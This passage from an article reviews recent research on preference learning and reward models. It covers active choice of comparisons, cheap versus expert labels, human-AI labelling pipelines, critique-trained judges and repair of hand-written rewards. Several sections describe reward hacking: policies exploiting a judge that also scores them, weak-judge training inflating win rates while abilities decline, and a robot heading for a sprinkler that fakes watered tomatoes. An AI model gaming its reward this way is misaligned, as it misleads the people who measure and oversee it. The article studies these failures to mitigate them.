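The policies could move far from the original reference policy because the penalty only kept each one close to a running average of its own recent versions. Earlier methods of this type collapsed after enough training, and the researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro both supplied the labels and judged the final responses, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's mistakes would have had a higher measured win rate. The experiment therefore shows that the method learns a given judge's preferences quickly, but not that people would like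 the result.

Choosing comparisons by disagreement, like using an ensemble of reward models, misses errors that all the networks share, and these hundred networks have almost all of their parameters in common. Suppose one comparison in 200 depends on confident padding, and all the networks wrongly score the padded response higher. Among 20,000 comparisons chosen at random, about 100 would reveal the mistake. If people label only disputed pairs, they might see none of these comparisons. Using a small share of the labels on random pairs would help catch such errors.

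### How well random choice does

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from choosing which comparisons to label, rather than picking them at random. The researchers trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimisation, collecting AI labels on the policy's latest responses during training. Half the runs picked pairs at random. The others first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, and then the pairs with the largest difference in the reward implied by the policy. This gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each round took about 20 times as long.

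The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Both collect fresh responses, which Oh and colleagues suggest are informative enough to make random choice a strong competitor. Their selection rule is also very different from the other paper's. It favors pairs with a large difference in implied reward, which often means that the policy already clearly ranks one response above the other. Other rules do the reverse, such as one described in *CoAct* (2026) that picks the pairs whose outcome is hardest for the model to predict. Oh and colleagues tested only one rule, so their result is better evidence against that rule than against choosing comparisons in general. The extra computing time would also matter less if each label took a person ten minutes.

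The savings in labels probably also depend on the problem. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) notes that earlier theory mostly gives worst-case guarantees, and derives a guarantee that depends on how hard the particular set of preferences is to learn.

In the same experiments, policies optimised against a small, weak judge often won over 90% of comparisons with their starting versions, according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10%. Choosing comparisons instead of drawing them at random sometimes helped. For a 2-billion-parameter model trained with the weak judge, the average change in benchmark accuracy was −12.4 with random pairs and −0.4 with chosen ones. The average for random pairs was so low because some runs collapsed completely. The benefit of choosing pairs was much smaller with stronger starting models.

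Neither method helps much if the policy never produces a good response for people to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) addresses this by collecting candidate responses from a pool of language models, then choosing which pairs to label. This could recover good responses that the current policy has stopped giving, but people would also spend some time labeling responses it would never give.

### Cheap labels and a few expert ones

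Hilton expected developers to collect many cheap labels and a smaller number of careful ones. In medicine, for example, student doctors could supply most of the labels and experienced doctors the rest. Simply mixing the two doesn't work well, because the policy will mostly learn from the students, who supply more labels.

Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give conditions under which the cheap labels provably reduce the number of expert labels needed. Call the policy that the students' preferences would produce the student policy, and the one that the experts' preferences would produce the expert policy. The conditions are:

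1. The student policy treats two prompts identically exactly when the expert policy does.
2. Whatever mix of responses the expert policy gives to some prompt, the student policy gives to some prompt too, though perhaps to the wrong one.
3. A small number of coordinates, D, is enough to describe all these mixes of responses.
4. If the student policy treats two prompts similarly, the expert policy doesn't treat them very differently.

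In their example, two students in their twenties wake up with headaches. A student doctor and an expert both recognise that the cases are alike. The student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers, while the expert knows that a headache after lying down can be serious and orders a blood test. Because the student doctor makes the same mistake for every such patient, a few expert labels can correct it for the whole group.

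Following the same logic, the developers first use the cheap labels to train the policy to group prompts and to write the range of possible responses. They then freeze those parts of the policy and use the expert labels to train a small adapter between them, which changes which responses the policy gives to each group of prompts.

Zhu and colleagues point out that crowd workers without medical training probably wouldn't meet the first condition. If they see no difference between a headache on waking and one after a long day at work, the frozen part of the policy gives both the same coordinates, and the adapter has to treat them the same way. Adding expert labels can't separate the two unless the developers retrain the frozen part. Cheap labellers can therefore be consistently wrong, as long as they notice the distinctions that matter to experts. Fewer people will be able to do this as tasks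 become more specialised.

The theorem is more useful for deciding whom to hire than for setting a budget. Its bound on the number of expert labels grows exponentially with D, rather than with the much larger number of coordinates needed without the cheap labels. But even with D at 5, an allowed error of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the bound is about 10^20 labels. The theorem also assumes the first stage learned its parts perfectly. The 2024 version of the paper has no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how such a policy behaves under heavy optimisation.

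### People and AI models labelling together

AI models can also do most of the labelling while people check a small part of it. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with 40 million pairs of responses from public datasets and kept 26 million.

The first stage covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. People carefully checked the labels on some pairs, and language models labelled the rest. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair the reward model got wrong or had low confidence in, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs for the language models to label next. The language models were given similar human-labelled examples to guide their labelling.

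The second stage used no human labour. The researchers trained a separate reward model only on the human-checked labels and kept a pair only if its label agreed with that model and with either the language models or the best reward model from the first stage.

The quality of the pairs mattered far more than their number. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the starting reward model, but about 290,000 of the checked pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Filtering by language models without human guidance raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3.

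The way people worked made a large difference too:

| What the labellers had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good response needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools, under strict rules | 74.2 |

Each row is based on a different set of pairs, which alone could explain differences of up to 0.6 points. The first gain may therefore be due to chance, but the last is too large for that. For tasks that are hard to judge, it may be better to collect fewer labels and give labelers the time and tools to check facts and run code.

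The filters could all make the same mistake. If the language models and both reward models give high scores to a confident wrong answer, the second stage keeps the pairs that reward it and discards those that don't. An error that affects 1% of the final dataset would appear in 260,000 pairs, all teaching the same error. The researchers also improved their scores by reversing the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back, which would strengthen any such error. People could find it only if their own checks happened to cover it.

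Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, including some designed to expose a bias towards style. On the hardest of these comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5%, compared with 54.0% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The reward models also did well at best-of-n, where results kept improving with more candidates in nearly every case. When Oh and colleagues used one of the reward models as a judge in policy training, it damaged general abilities less than their weak judge did. This result is encouraging, but they used the same reward model to measure its win rates.

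### More information from each label

A model that guesses which of two responses people prefer will be right half the time, so a correct choice doesn't show that its reasoning was sound. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied AI judges that write a critique before choosing. In 20% to 30% of the cases where leading judges chose correctly, the critique was flawed. For example, one judge preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution for its structure and called both factually correct, while a human critic had preferred it because the other answer contained historical errors.

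Wang and colleagues therefore rewarded a judge both for choosing correctly and for making the same main points as a human critic. On a test set from the same source as the human critiques, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter judge from 71.3% to 73.8%. To avoid needing a human critique for every pair, they also trained a model to predict how well a critique would match a human one.

That second model is also a proxy, and its accuracy fell as the judge's critiques changed during training. Continuously updating it on the pairs with human critiques kept it accurate. The researchers also used the finished judge to train a policy for 100 steps. Other AI models preferred this policy to one trained with a judge that had learned from choices alone, by 52% to 39%. This tested the judge under optimisation, but only briefly, and no people evaluated the results.

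### Learning a reward from web text

*Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (ICLR 2026) uses no human labels. It turns the beginnings and endings of web documents into preference data, presumably by treating a document's real ending as better than some alternative. Training on 11 million tokens of mostly mathematical text improved accuracy on RewardBench v2 by up to 7.7 percentage points on average, and by up to 16.1 points on maths questions. Accuracy on safety also improved.

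At 500 tokens per document, 11 million tokens is about 22,000 documents. This is probably too little text to teach the model much new mathematics. More likely, it helps the model use what it learned in pretraining to tell good continuations from bad ones.

The method assumes that what people write is a good guide to what they want. This is reasonable for mathematics, where published solutions are usually correct, but less so for a question about a headache, because the web contains plenty of fluent bad advice and the reward model may learn to favour text that merely looks typical. The reward models improved mathematical results in both best-of-n and policy training, where they matched or beat similar-sized models trained on labelled preferences. But programs can check mathematical answers, so developers need human labels least in this subject.

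### Correcting a hand-written reward

For some tasks, people can write a reward that captures most of what they want and use labels only to fix its mistakes. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a neural network learns a correction to add to a hand-written reward. In each round, the researchers train a policy on the corrected reward, compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and use the resulting labels to update the correction.

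The training objective favours small corrections to the hand-written reward. If that reward already ranks two runs correctly, the correction for both should stay close to zero. If it ranks them wrongly, the objective favours lowering the reward of the worse run over raising the reward of the better one. This suits typical reward hacking, in which the hand-written reward overrates some bad behaviour.

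One test was a simple game in which a robot has to water tomatoes. A sprinkler makes all the tomatoes look watered, so a robot following the hand-written reward goes straight to it. The reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes, but comparing it with that robot's behavior is enough to show that the reward for going to the sprinkler is too high.

Two other methods did badly in this game. One also corrected the hand-written reward, but collected labels for the most uncertain pairs of runs from the current policy. Those runs all headed for the sprinkler, so it learned only about the tomatoes on the way. Choosing the most uncertain pair helps little if all the available runs make the same mistake. The other method learned a reward from scratch. After 1,800 labels, it had learned that being next to a tomato is good, and the robot stayed beside one tomato forever.

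The number of labels depended on the task:

| Task | Labels per round | Labels after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | 361 | 722 |
| Traffic | 361 | 722 |
| Glucose control | 1,521 | 3,042 |
| Pandemic policy | 6,241 | 12,482 |

After two rounds, the method was well ahead of all the alternatives on every task except traffic, where it tied with learning from scratch. The researchers chose the label counts partly to limit computing costs, so the counts aren't the minimum each task needs. The labels also provide less independent information than their number suggests. The 361 labels come from comparing each of 19 runs of one policy with each of 19 runs of the other, so every run appears in 19 comparisons.

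Unlike most of the other methods, this one was tested with full reinforcement learning on the learned reward in every round. It mostly worked, apart from the decline in glucose control when training continued for much longer. But the labels were simulated from the true reward, with some random errors. A person would have to compare entire runs, and at a minute per comparison, the first round of the pandemic task alone would take 104 hours. The simulated labels also always reflected the political cost of lockdowns, which real labellers might not always consider.
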